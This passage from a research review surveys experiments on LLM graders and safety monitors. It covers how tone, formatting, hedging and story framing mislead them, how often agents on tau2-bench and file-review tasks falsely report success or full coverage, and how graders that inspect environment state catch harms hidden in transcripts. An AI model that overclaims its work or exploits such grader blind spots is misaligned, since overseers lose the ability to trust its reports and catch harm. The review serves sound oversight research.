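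Stricter instructions help somewhat. The rewriting prompt in *BiasScope* (2026) requires the model to keep the core content, the final answer and, in most cases, the length. But it also includes the instruction to work by "emphasizing key points or reasoning paths", which could make an argument more convincing. Researchers can also check the rewrites afterwards. In a human evaluation for *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), perceived quality did not measurably change after a model altered the sentiment, length or citations of answers. Such a check would catch large changes, but it could easily miss a single step dropped from a set of dangerous instructions.

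### Rewriting twice to cancel side effects

Reber and colleagues propose a correction that works even when the rewrites are imperfect. They designed it for reward models, graders that give each reply a numeric score, which developers use to train other models.

The correction estimates an average treatment effect, a term from the statistics of cause and effect. Imagine every reply in two versions that are identical except that one, *Y*(1), is polite and the other, *Y*(0), is blunt. If *R* is the grader's score, the average treatment effect of politeness is

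ATE = E[*R*(*Y*(1)) − *R*(*Y*(0))],

where E stands for the average over all replies. Nobody has such perfect pairs, so researchers have to approximate them.

The crudest approach is to compare the average scores of polite and blunt replies in an existing collection. This is misleading if the polite replies also tend to be longer or better spelled. A better approach is to have a model rewrite each blunt reply politely and compare the rewrite's score with the original's. This keeps the topic the same, but rewriting also changes things other than politeness, and the difference in scores includes the effects of those changes.

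RATE adds one more step. The model rewrites the polite version to make it blunt again, and the researcher compares the two rewrites with each other. Both have passed through the rewriting model, so both have the corrected spelling and the tidier sentences, and these shared improvements cancel out. In an invented example, a grader gives the following scores:

| Text | Score |
|---|---|
| Blunt original | 6.0 |
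| Polite rewrite | 7.0 |
| Polite rewrite made blunt again | 6.6 |

Comparing the original with the polite rewrite suggests that politeness adds 7.0 − 6.0 = 1.0 point. Comparing the polite rewrite with the blunt one gives 7.0 − 6.6 = 0.4. The remaining 0.6, more than half of the apparent effect, is the difference between the original and the blunt rewrite. Both are blunt, but only the second went through the rewriting model, so this difference measures the side effects of rewriting.

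The "task rabbit" sample shows the same pattern with real scores. A reward model gave 0.077 to the original question, 0.108 to the cheerful answer, and 0.094 to that answer after GPT-4o rewrote it to be negative again. The uncorrected effect of positive sentiment, measured against the original question, is 0.031. The corrected effect, measured against the negative rewrite, is only 0.014 because both rewrites answer the question.

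The model rewrites originally polite replies to be blunt, then makes them polite again. RATE averages the results for originally polite and originally blunt replies, weighted by the size of each group. Reber and colleagues also calculate each group's effect separately, since a grader may react differently to adding politeness than to removing it.

To check the method, the researchers tested whether starting a film review with a vowel affects its score, which it should not. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. In one example, the reward model gave −7.6 to the misspelled original, −5.6 to a rewrite that started with a consonant, and −5.6 to a second rewrite that started with a vowel again. The uncorrected comparison, between the original and the first rewrite, therefore attributes a 2-point loss to the vowel, while the corrected comparison, between the two rewrites,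 finds no effect. Across all the reviews, the uncorrected estimate moved further from zero as the researchers added more typos, while the corrected estimate stayed close to zero.

### When the correction fails

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is right on average if two assumptions hold. Both can fail when the feature is tone.

RATE assumes that the side effects of a rewrite do not depend on its direction. For example, the model must be as likely to fix a typo when it makes a text polite as when it makes it blunt. The criminal justice sample violates this assumption because the claim about the degree reverses whenever the sentiment does. The corrected effect in that sample is 0.070, five times as large as in the "task rabbit" sample, and much of it presumably comes from that claim. In a safety experiment, if the model added a warning to each polite version and removed it from each blunt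 one, RATE would count the effect of the warning as an effect of politeness.

The side effects must also not build up from one rewrite to the next. A model can correct a typo only once, but it might add a little explanation each time. Suppose each rewrite in the invented example adds 0.3 points' worth of explanation. The polite rewrite then scores 7.0, including 0.7 for politeness and 0.3 for explanation. The second rewrite loses the politeness but gains another 0.3 for explanation, so it scores 6.6. RATE would report the difference of 0.4, which is lower than the true effect of 0.7.

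The other assumption is that the effects add up, so that fixing the spelling adds the same number of points to a polite reply as to a blunt one. This is plausible for numeric scores but less so for the safe/unsafe verdicts common in safety work. If the side effects alone change a harmful reply's verdict to "safe", both rewrites get that verdict and RATE shows no effect of politeness, even if politeness alone would also have changed the verdict.

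Even with these limits, rewriting twice is better than rewriting once, and it is cheap. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to have GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice. They still had to read samples to judge whether the rewrites were good enough, which they acknowledge is subjective.

### Safety graders on lists, news reports and stories

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested safety graders on rewritten replies. They took 100 replies from JailbreakBench, half of them unsafe, and had a language model rewrite each one as a bulleted list, as a formal news report and as a story. A person who couldn't see the original labels then labeled the new versions. These labels matched the originals for every list and story and for 99% of the news reports.

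The four graders were WildGuard, Llama Guard 3, Google's guard model ShieldGemma, and a version of Llama 2 that the makers of the HarmBench benchmark had trained to recognize harmful replies. In each cell of the table, the first number is the percentage of unsafe replies that the grader called safe (the false-negative rate), and the second is the percentage of safe replies that it called unsafe (the false-positive rate):

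| Grader | Original | List | News report | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12 / 22 | 14 / 16 | 24 / 20 | 36 / 14 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50 / 10 | 48 / 10 | 52 / 8 | 70 / 4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4 / 12 | 2 / 12 | 4 / 16 | 2 / 18 |
| WildGuard | 2 / 12 | 2 / 10 | 2 / 10 | 12 / 6 |

Rewriting replies as stories had the largest effect. The HarmBench classifier missed 6 of the 50 unsafe replies in their original form and 18 in story form, a rise of 24 percentage points. So at least 12 of its 44 correct "unsafe" verdicts flipped, a rate of 27% or more. By the same calculation, ShieldGemma's flip rate was at least 40% and WildGuard's at least 10%. WildGuard's figure is based on a net change of only five verdicts. If those were the only changes, all five would go in the same direction by chance about 6% of the time.

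These three graders also raised fewer false alarms on stories, so the story form seems to have made them more lenient overall, not just less accurate. Llama Guard 3 became stricter, calling nine of the 50 safe stories unsafe, compared with six of the originals.

The formal news tone had much less effect. It doubled the unsafe replies that the HarmBench classifier missed, from 6 to 12, but changed the other graders' misses by at most one. Lists had little effect on any grader's misses and made all four graders slightly more accurate.

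The flip rates for stories are far above the 2% or so that Zhou and colleagues measured for tone-only additions on their two most vulnerable graders, but a story differs from an ordinary reply in much more than tone. It may also have characters, a setting and invented events. The fresh human labels make it unlikely that the rewriting model turned harmful replies into harmless ones, but a yes/no label doesn't show whether a reply became vaguer while remaining unsafe. Eiras and colleagues also didn't turn the stories back into ordinary replies, as RATE would require, so side effects of the rewriting could account for part of the increase. The experiment shows that presentation can mislead safety graders, but it is only indirect evidence about politeness because none of the three styles is polite or apologetic.

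### Emotional tone in general grading

In most rewriting experiments, the grader has to pick the more accurate or more helpful answer rather than the safer one. These experiments have covered a wider range of tones than those on safety.

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Justice or Prejudice?*. They had six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, grade two answers to each of 500 math and science questions by choosing one. GPT-4o then rewrote one answer in each pair in an emotional tone, and the graders chose again. The graders kept their original choice in only 65% to 80% of cases, depending on the model. When they saw the identical pair twice, they made the same choice at least 97% of the time, so random variation can't explain the difference.

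The graders generally judged an answer less favorably after it was rewritten in an emotional tone. Their accuracy fell when the better answer was rewritten this way and tended to rise when the worse one was. A cheerful tone had the least effect and a fearful tone the most.

These results are weak evidence about ordinary friendliness. In one of the paper's illustrations, an answer to an arithmetic question begins with "Regrettably" and laments the cruelty of reality. A grader could reasonably lower the score for bad writing. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) also includes politeness in its definition of sentiment, whereas Ye and colleagues tested emotions such as fear. A grader could easily dislike fearful answers and still favor courteous ones.

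Newer graders seem less sensitive to emotional tone. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested 18 graders on pairs of replies that people had already ranked. (This is a different team from the Zhou and colleagues who studied safety verdicts.) Gemini 2.0 Flash removed a feature such as cheerfulness from the better reply and added it to the worse one. The table gives the flip rates in percent for seven of the graders. Prometheus is a small model trained specifically for grading, and Skywork is a reward model:

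| Grader | Emotional tone | Assertiveness | Agreement with the user | Formatting | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.3 | 35.3 | 39.7 | 41.1 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.5 | 5.9 | 8.1 | 22.1 | 11.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.7 | 11.6 | 9.2 | 17.6 | 22.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 11.9 | 12.2 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.6 | 17.7 | 26.9 | 22.4 | 41.2 |
| Prometheus 7B | 51.4 | 68.4 | 45.4 | 53.2 | 51.2 |
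| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 8B) | 4.7 | 6.3 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 15.5 |

For every grader in the table except Prometheus, emotional tone had the smallest effect of the five features, and either formatting or length had the largest.

The exact flip rates are uncertain because of how the pairs were rewritten and selected. The rewriting model changed both replies in opposite directions, which should produce more flips than changing only one. The selection of pairs probably reduced the number of flips. To remove faulty rewrites, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge each new pair and kept only those where it still preferred the reply that people had preferred. This left 397 of 500 pairs for emotional tone, 351 for assertiveness and about 300 for each of the other three features. Because Gemini 2.5 Pro is also a grader, the filter removed any sound pair where the new tone led it to choose the other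 reply. Other graders would probably have found those pairs difficult too.

The flip rates also leave out corrections. Across the study's 12 tests, some of which involve no rewriting, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 384 new errors but corrected 291 old ones, so its accuracy fell by only 2 percentage points. GPT-3.5 Turbo made 1,087 new errors and corrected 118 old ones, and its accuracy fell by more than 21 points.

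### Graders prefer flattery more than people do

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used RATE's double rewrite, which makes theirs one of the better-controlled experiments on general quality. They tested length, lists, jargon, vagueness and flattery. For each feature, they took 100 questions, produced a pair of rewrites for each question, and had three people vote on which version was better. The flattering versions agree with the user's opinion and praise the question, with phrases such as "You're absolutely right to ask".

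Three chat models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. This effect is much larger than the one Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found for a friendly closing offer, perhaps because these replies are agreeable throughout. But the flattering rewrites also endorse the user's opinion, which adds a claim, so it is unclear how much of the preference comes from the pleasant tone alone. The graders were also not judging safety.

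Reward models did not have this problem. They chose flattering replies about as often as people did, but their choices differed from people's more than half the time on vague replies and replies full of jargon. Averaged over the five features, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

### Formatting and length

Formatting is not tone, but it is another way for a reply to look careful without being better. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five graders 50 pairs of replies with the same content. One reply in each pair was plain prose, and the other used Markdown, a simple code for headings, bullet points and bold type. Each grader saw every pair in both orders. The score in the table is the share of choices for Markdown minus the share for prose. The other columns cover a subset of 30 pairs, which two people also judged:

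| Grader | Score for Markdown, all 50 pairs | Chose Markdown, 30 pairs | Chose prose, 30 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | 97% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | 90% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | 83% | 17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | 73% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | 53% | 40% |
| Two people | – | 57% | 43% |

Four of the five graders strongly preferred Markdown, while the human annotators preferred it only slightly. The human figure has a margin of error of about 13 points, and one of the annotators was Soumik. The two annotators agreed on only 53% of the pairs, which suggests that people have no settled preference between the two formats.

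Other evidence suggests that people do like structure, at least in some settings. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models strongly favored lists over prose, yet their choices between the two conflicted with the human majority only about 15% of the time. In a sample of the human-labeled data used to train those models, when only one of two replies was structured, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. The preference may also depend on the subject. In Soumik's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 always chose Markdown for mathematics and factual questions, where headings and lists can make an answer easier to follow, but had no preference in creative writing. Some of what looks like bias may therefore be a reasonable judgment about readability. Readability doesn't justify the same preference in safety judgments, because formatting doesn't make dangerous instructions safer.

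The results for length are mixed. Soumik compared short answers with versions about 2.8 times as long that added no facts. Llama 3.3 70B (+0.44), Gemini 2.5 Pro (+0.40) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (+0.24) preferred the longer version, GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04), and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter one (−0.12). When Soumik cut the shorter answer off partway, all five graders chose the complete one at least 88% of the time.

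Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the length bias reported for reward models comes from poor measurement. They found a large apparent preference for length when they compared the average scores of long and short replies in existing collections, but a considerably smaller one when they used RATE. Long replies there probably differ from short ones in other ways that raise their scores.

### Most graders punish hedging

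*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* measured the bias against hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" using EMBER, a benchmark that concerns factual correctness rather than safety. GPT-4o inserted common expressions of doubt or confidence into existing answers, and human annotators then checked and refined the wording. Unintended changes are less of a concern here than in a full rewrite because the edits are lighter.

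In one part of the benchmark, the grader sees a question, a reference answer and one reply, and decides whether the reply is correct. In the other, it has to pick the correct reply from a pair. The table covers replies that really are correct. The first three columns of results give the percentage of GPT-4's correct answers that the grader accepted, and the last two give the percentage of pairs in which it picked the correct reply:

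| Grader | Single: no added phrase | Single: confident | Single: hedged | Pair: no added phrases | Pair: only the correct reply hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0 | 90.1 | 47.8 | 77.0 | 46.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8 | 94.4 | 91.8 | 88.5 | 72.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6 | 77.9 | 77.4 | 77.3 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5 | 86.5 | 88.5 | 92.9 | 86.3 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 91.2 | 73.7 | 93.3 | 88.3 |

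When judging answers one at a time, most graders accepted fewer correct answers if they were hedged. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of the plain correct answers but only 73.7% of the hedged ones, and Llama 3 8B rejected more than half of the hedged ones. GPT-4 Turbo was an exception and accepted slightly more of the answers when they were hedged. When comparing two replies, all five graders were less likely to pick the correct one if only that one was hedged. Adding expressions of confidence left acceptance unchanged or reduced it by up to 5 points.

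Hedging also made most graders more likely to reject wrong answers. GPT-4o rejected 82.1% of GPT-4's wrong answers when they had no hedge and 88.6% when they had one. The graders appear to treat doubt as a sign of error, whether or not the answer is wrong. EMBER's graders were given the reference answer, so they did not need to guess from the hedge. Outside the benchmark, that guess could be sensible, because a model that says it is unsure may well be wrong more often.

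Hedging made almost no difference to the accuracy of people given the same task. Nine annotators, three for each version, judged 100 answers each. Their accuracy was 87.3% for both plain and confident answers, and 87.0% for hedged ones.

The penalty for hedging is large enough to reverse a comparison between models. With Llama 3 70B as the grader, GPT-4o's replies beat those of the older GPT-3.5 Turbo 58.6% of the time. When the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's replies alone, its win rate fell to 22.8%. The experiment added hedges even to answers that gave no reason for doubt, so a model that hedged only when it had reason to would lose less.

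## Records of agents whose confident reports were false

In the experiments so far, researchers wrote or edited the text that graders saw. They can also collect transcripts that agents produced on their own, check each one against the environment state, and see whether graders notice when a confident report is false. These transcripts have natural wording, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of wording itself, because agents that report confidently and agents that admit failure also differ in what they did.

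### How Advani identified false successes

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) uses 9,876 published transcripts from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated customers' requests to an airline, a shop or a telecom company. The agents ran on eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. After each conversation, software checks whether the environment ended in the state the task required. By this check, 8,146 runs succeeded and 1,730 failed.

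Advani sorted the failed runs by the agent's last message, using two lists of phrases. One list contains claims of completion, such as "successfully", "has been" and "all set". The other contains admissions, such as "I cannot", "unable to process" and "I am sorry". A failed run counts as a false success if its last message has a claim and no admission, and as an honest failure if it has an admission and no claim. Runs with both or neither count as ambiguous.

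| Domain | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 21% |

The 616 false successes make up 6% of all runs. Their share of a model's failures ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model that often didn't check whether an action had worked and instead reasoned that it should have. The figure for telecom may be low because customers there can operate and check the system themselves, but with only one such domain and 15 cases, other explanations are possible.

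In a human check of 200 failed runs, the labels matched those from the phrase lists 91.5% of the time. A false report that also says "I am sorry" is labeled ambiguous, so the false successes are all confident by definition, and the study can't show how graders treat apologetic false reports.

The other benchmark, AppWorld, doesn't require a phrase list, because its coding agents write "success" or "fail" to a database when they finish tasks in simulated email, payment and shopping apps. Advani used two agent designs that sometimes report failure, and kept the 1,879 failed runs in which the agent had recorded a status. The agent had recorded success in 75.8% of them. This share is high partly because it leaves out 1,042 runs in which the same designs stopped without recording anything. If those count as failures, the share falls to 49%. The models are also old, with GPT-4o among the best.

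### Graders barely separated false success from true success

Advani gave five graders about 300 of the tau2-bench transcripts, split roughly evenly among true successes, false successes and honest failures. Each grader output a verdict on whether the agent had completed the task and a confidence level for that verdict, and Advani converted these into a failure score.

The results use AUROC, the probability that the grader gives a randomly chosen false success a higher failure score than a randomly chosen true success. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect separation gives 1, and a figure below 0.5 means the grader tends to give true successes the higher failure scores.

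| Grader | Full transcript | Closing message removed | All agent prose removed | Checklist added | Turn-by-turn review | Task specification added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.54 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
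| o3-mini | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.51 | – |

No grader reached 0.65 under any prompt. With roughly 100 transcripts of each kind, each figure has a margin of error of about 0.08, so most of the figures in the table are indistinguishable from guessing. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, did no better than the others. Even the benchmark's specification, which lists the expected actions, helped little.

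The transcripts did contain usable clues. A simple classifier that counts words and word pairs scored 0.85 on tasks it had not seen in training. Unlike the graders, it had labeled examples to learn from, and its score fell to about 0.70 when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse.

Advani's most striking comparison is less sound. When each method flags the most suspicious 10% of runs, a similar classifier reportedly catches 72% of the false successes and the best grader only 13%. But the reported precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs and about 45% of the grader's. At the 45% rate, even a perfect method that flags 10% of runs can catch only 22% of the false successes.

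### Honest failures looked worse than false reports

Advani also compared false successes with honest failures. Both groups failed, so a perfect grader would score them similarly, with an AUROC near 0.5. Across all five graders and five prompts, the AUROC ranged from 0.18 to 0.30, meaning the honest failure got the worse score in roughly 70% to 82% of pairs.

Because the honest agents reported their failures, the graders correctly concluded that those agents had failed, but the graders gave the false reports too much credit. A developer who ranks agents by such scores would therefore favor an agent that hides its failures over one that admits them.

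### Whether confident closings are the cause

Advani argues that graders treat confident closing language as evidence of completion. On a scale from 0 to 1, three graders gave transcripts with confident vocabulary failure scores 0.27 to 0.36 lower than transcripts with admissions of failure. But this comparison appears to pool all outcomes, so the confident group includes runs that succeeded, and even a perfect grader would give it lower failure scores. The comparison within failed runs is better evidence because both groups have the same outcome.

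A small experiment tested the explanation more directly by having GPT-4o rewrite the closing messages of 50 honest failures as confident reports of success, with the tool calls left unchanged. In one transcript, the agent's report that it could not process a refund became a report that the refund had gone through. Among the 45 transcripts in which the agent had explicitly admitted failure, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdict on 11, or 24%. With so few transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be between 14% and 39%.

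The closing message therefore influences some verdicts. But the rewriting replaced an admission with a false claim, so the experiment doesn't isolate tone. It also had no control in which GPT-4o reworded the message without changing its claims. About three-quarters of the verdicts stayed the same, even though the new message contradicted the original.

Other results suggest that confident closings aren't the whole explanation. When Advani removed the closing message, the five graders' average AUROC for telling false from true success rose by only 0.03, and removing everything the agent wrote to the customer raised it by only 0.02. The gains should be much larger if closings were the main problem. Wording explains the scores for honest failures even less well, since the range of 0.18 to 0.30 includes the transcripts without agent prose. The graders must have found some other sign of failure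 in those transcripts. An agent that gives up has probably changed fewer records than one that did most of the job and then overstated its success, and the tool log would show the difference.

Graders also did poorly on AppWorld, where they saw only a sequence of tool calls. The best AUROC was 0.54, which Advani presents as another failure to detect false success. But this test compared false successes only with honest failures, so a grader that correctly judged every run incomplete would also score about 0.5. Scores well below 0.5 are more informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.37 on the bare sequence and 0.27 with a checklist, so it tended to rank the honest failures as worse even though it read no prose. Advani suggests that graders treat long, complex sequences of actions as a sign of completion.

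So confident wording probably contributes to the errors, along with the amount of visible work. Correlations in existing records can't show how much each contributes, because agents that sound confident also tend to act differently. Experiments avoid this problem when they plant one known fault in a correct run and leave the rest unchanged, as *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) does.

### Some recorded failures may be successes

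Advani's results also depend on the benchmark being right about which runs failed. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, had three experts review 112 runs from tau2-bench's retail section. The experts disagreed with the benchmark on 11 runs, including eight in which the agent had done the job but the benchmark recorded a failure. In one case, an agent correctly told a customer that the remaining flights cost $708, but the benchmark required the figure 1628, which included reservations the customer was canceling.

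Eight errors in 112 runs is about 7%. At that rate, about 290 of the 895 retail failures in Advani's data would really be successes. In most of them, the agent would presumably end by truthfully claiming it had finished, and the phrase lists would label that a false success. A grader that correctly passed these runs would be marked wrong. Advani's human check would not have caught this, because that check covered only how the agent closed the conversation, not whether the benchmark was right.

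The estimate is rough because it comes from one model's runs and a small number of errors. Mislabeled runs may well have made the graders look worse than they are, but can't easily explain all of their poor performance. Three graders received the benchmark's own criteria, which should have let them reproduce its verdicts, including the mistaken ones, and they still scored only 0.53 to 0.63.

### Satisfied customers and failed tasks

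People are also poor at telling from a conversation whether an agent succeeded. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) asked three people to rate 150 tau2-bench conversations as if they were the customer, showing them the messages but not the tool calls. The agent had failed in 57.5% of the 40 conversations the raters found satisfying, almost exactly the failure rate of the whole sample. High ratings for respect and tone were no better a guide, since the agent had failed in 63.6% of the conversations that received them.

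The researchers gave a much larger set of conversations to two kinds of language-model grader. One received only the conversation and rated how it felt to a customer. The other also received the task and the tool calls, and its rubric ranked company policy and task resolution above politeness.

| Rater | Failure rate among conversations it approved | Failure rate among all conversations | AUROC |
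|---|---|---|---|
| People, rating satisfaction | 57.5% | 57.3% | 0.44 |
| Grader, rating satisfaction | 32.7% | 40.2% | 0.49 |
| Grader, checking policy and task | 20.0% | 40.2% | 0.73 |

AUROC measures how well the ratings separate successful conversations from failed ones. The grader that checked policy and task did far better than the one that rated satisfaction. Its AUROC of 0.73 is higher than that of any language-model grader in Advani's study, but the tests differ. The failures here include honest ones and many by weak models such as Llama 3.1 8B, which are presumably easier to spot than false successes by strong models. This grader approved 63 of the 150 conversations that people rated, a set that contained more failures, and 30 of those 63 had failed.

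In one case, a simulated customer asked an agent to change all pending T-shirt orders to a purple, small, V-neck shirt in polyester. The agent reported, "Both modifications have been completed successfully", and the customer ended the conversation satisfied. Both graders gave 7 out of 7, and the human raters gave 5.5. But the agent had left one pending order unchanged, so the task had failed. Twelve of its 13 tool calls were correct. Even a grader unaffected by the cheerful report could easily miss the omission, because noticing it requires checking the list of orders against the list of changes.

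An agent can also please people without completing anything. Bodhwani and colleagues limited one version of an agent to six steps per conversation, too few to finish any task. People gave it an average satisfaction rating of 4.64 out of 7, the second highest of the 12 versions tested. The grader that checked policy and task gave it 2.70, but gave each of the eight working versions at least 4.07.

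Errors on individual conversations matter less when a developer averages over many conversations. The same type of grader ranked 25 agents in nearly the same order as their true success rates, with a rank correlation of 0.94. But when two agents' success rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, as they often do when developers have to choose between agents, it ranked the worse one higher 31% of the time.

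### How often recent agents overclaim

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured how often newer agents misreport their work. They gave 12 models five file-review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service. The files fit within each model's input limit. The researchers used the tool log to check whether each agent had opened every file it was asked to review, and counted a file as opened if even one distinctive line from it appeared in the log.

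Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In most of these incomplete reviews, the final report either falsely claimed complete coverage or didn't mention the gap:

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Of these: falsely claimed complete coverage | Of these: left the gap unmentioned | Of these: admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
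| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| All 12 models | 68% | 53% | 28% | 20% |

Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed complete coverage missed 58% of them, while agents that had opened every file missed 32%. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77%. An admission of incomplete work is therefore useful evidence about a review's quality, and a grader would be justified in giving such a review a low mark for thoroughness. But it would be wrong to give a higher mark to an equally incomplete review that claims to be complete.

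These rates don't apply to agent work in general. The researchers designed the tasks to require thorough reading, because simpler file collections did not reliably produce the behavior. They also cite an analysis of 20,574 real coding sessions, in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the misaligned episodes found, not 22.58% of all sessions.

Smyth and colleagues did not test whether graders accept the false reports as true. Their grader received the list of unopened files along with the report, so it only had to compare the two. A grader given only the report cannot make that comparison.

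### Rule violations inside successful runs

These results are only indirect evidence about safety grading, because all of the studies tested whether an agent completed its task or described its work accurately, and mostly not whether it did any harm. A grader that overlooks a harmless failure, such as a missed T-shirt order, might still notice an agent deleting a customer's records, because the log would show the deletion but not the action the agent failed to take.

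*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) comes closer to measuring safety by checking successful runs for rule violations. The study used tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, with agents based on GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3. A GPT-5 grader received the company's policy, the correct solution and the whole transcript, and looked for problems such as forbidden actions, invented policies and made-up prices. It found at least one violation in 27% of GPT-5's successful runs and in up to 78% of Mistral's.

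The environment state can't reveal these violations because it matches the correct outcome, and tone doesn't reveal them either. The same grader scored whether each agent's language was professional and not dismissive. All three models averaged a perfect 1.00, although their violation rates differed widely.

The study also shows that a grader can find serious problems in polite transcripts when it has the rules and the correct solution to check against. Cao and colleagues examined all 131 successful airline runs that the grader had flagged, and confirmed 93.8% to 95.2% of them, depending on the model. They did not do the same for the successful runs it had passed, so the number of violations it missed is unknown.

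## Experiments that vary what the grader sees of an agent's work

If an agent's account of its work misleads a grader, one response is to give the grader other evidence. Several experiments keep the grading model and the agent's runs fixed and vary what the grader gets. It may get only the final reply, the whole transcript, or tools for inspecting the environment state. These experiments show how much a grader relies on the agent's account, but most can't separate the effect of the account's wording from the effect of missing information.

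### One grading model with three kinds of access

Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, ran the closest test so far of whether an agent's account can hide harm from a safety grader. They built three graders from the same language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, with the same definition of harm:

- The *transcript grader* reads the task, the record of the agent's actions and its final message, and gives a verdict in one pass.
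- The *state-only grader* never sees the transcript. It uses read-only tools to inspect what the agent left behind.
- The *combined grader* has both the transcript and the tools.

The runs came from three environments. In the first two, a file system and a web browser, agents carried out attacks such as copying private files, logging keystrokes, stealing saved passwords and corrupting browser data. The third, OS-Harm, is a public set of 150 recorded runs on a desktop computer. In some of these runs the user asks for something harmful, in others planted instructions hijack the agent, and in the rest the agent makes a harmful mistake unprompted. Because these runs were recorded, the state-only grader examined saved screens and files instead of a live system.

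The table gives the number of real harms that each grader caught. The "either" column counts a harm if the transcript grader or the state-only grader reported it:

| Environment | Real harms | Transcript | State only | Either | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File system | 44 | 30 | 39 | 41 | 40 of 43 |
| Browser | 22 | 5 | 21 | 21 | 20 |
| OS-Harm | 61 | 41 | 39 | 47 | 42 |
| All | 127 | 76 | 99 | 109 | 102 of 126 |

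Across the file system and the browser, the two separate graders caught 62 of 66 harms (94%), while the transcript grader alone caught 35 (53%). On OS-Harm, the gain was smaller, from 67% to 77%, and the state-only grader did slightly worse than the transcript grader.

This reversal may be partly due to how harm was labeled. In the first two environments, a program with full access to the system decided whether harm had occurred, so only harm visible in the environment state counted. In OS-Harm, people decided by reading the transcripts. In each environment, the grader that could see the kind of evidence used for labeling did better than the other grader.

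### Harms that only one source reveals

The transcript grader did worst on damage to saved browser data, where it caught none of 12 cases and the state-only grader caught 11. In one of them, the agent replaced the user's saved payment card with a decoy. The transcript shows that the agent saved a card, but not that it replaced another. The transcript grader probably did so much better in the file system because the effect of a shell command, unlike that of a click, is usually clear from the command itself.

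The state-only grader missed eight OS-Harm cases that the transcript grader caught, mostly because the harm consisted of obeying an instruction and the agent left the system unchanged. It couldn't tell from the file system whether a document had been deleted or had never existed. It also inspected one machine before a planted keylogger had recorded anything.

Most of these errors have nothing to do with tone. When a transcript doesn't show that a card was a decoy, a grader will miss the substitution however bluntly the agent writes. The gap between 53% and 94% therefore measures how much a second source of evidence helps, and only some unknown part of it could come from the agent's wording.

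The extra detection also brings more false alarms. On 86 harmless OS-Harm runs, the transcript grader raised 6 false alarms and the state-only grader raised 14. Flagging a run when either grader raised an alarm gave 15. The state-only grader raised no false alarms in the browser, but it reached no verdict on 26 of the 53 harmless runs there, which makes the result weaker evidence that it avoids false alarms.

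Setia and colleagues suggest rechecking runs on which the two graders disagree. In OS-Harm, the graders agreed on 123 of the 147 runs that both judged, and 19 of those shared verdicts (15%) were wrong. They disagreed on the other 24 runs, 14 of which were actually harmful. A developer who skipped the recheck and counted a run as harmful if either grader did would be wrong on 29 of the 147 runs (20%).

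### A grader with both sources investigated less

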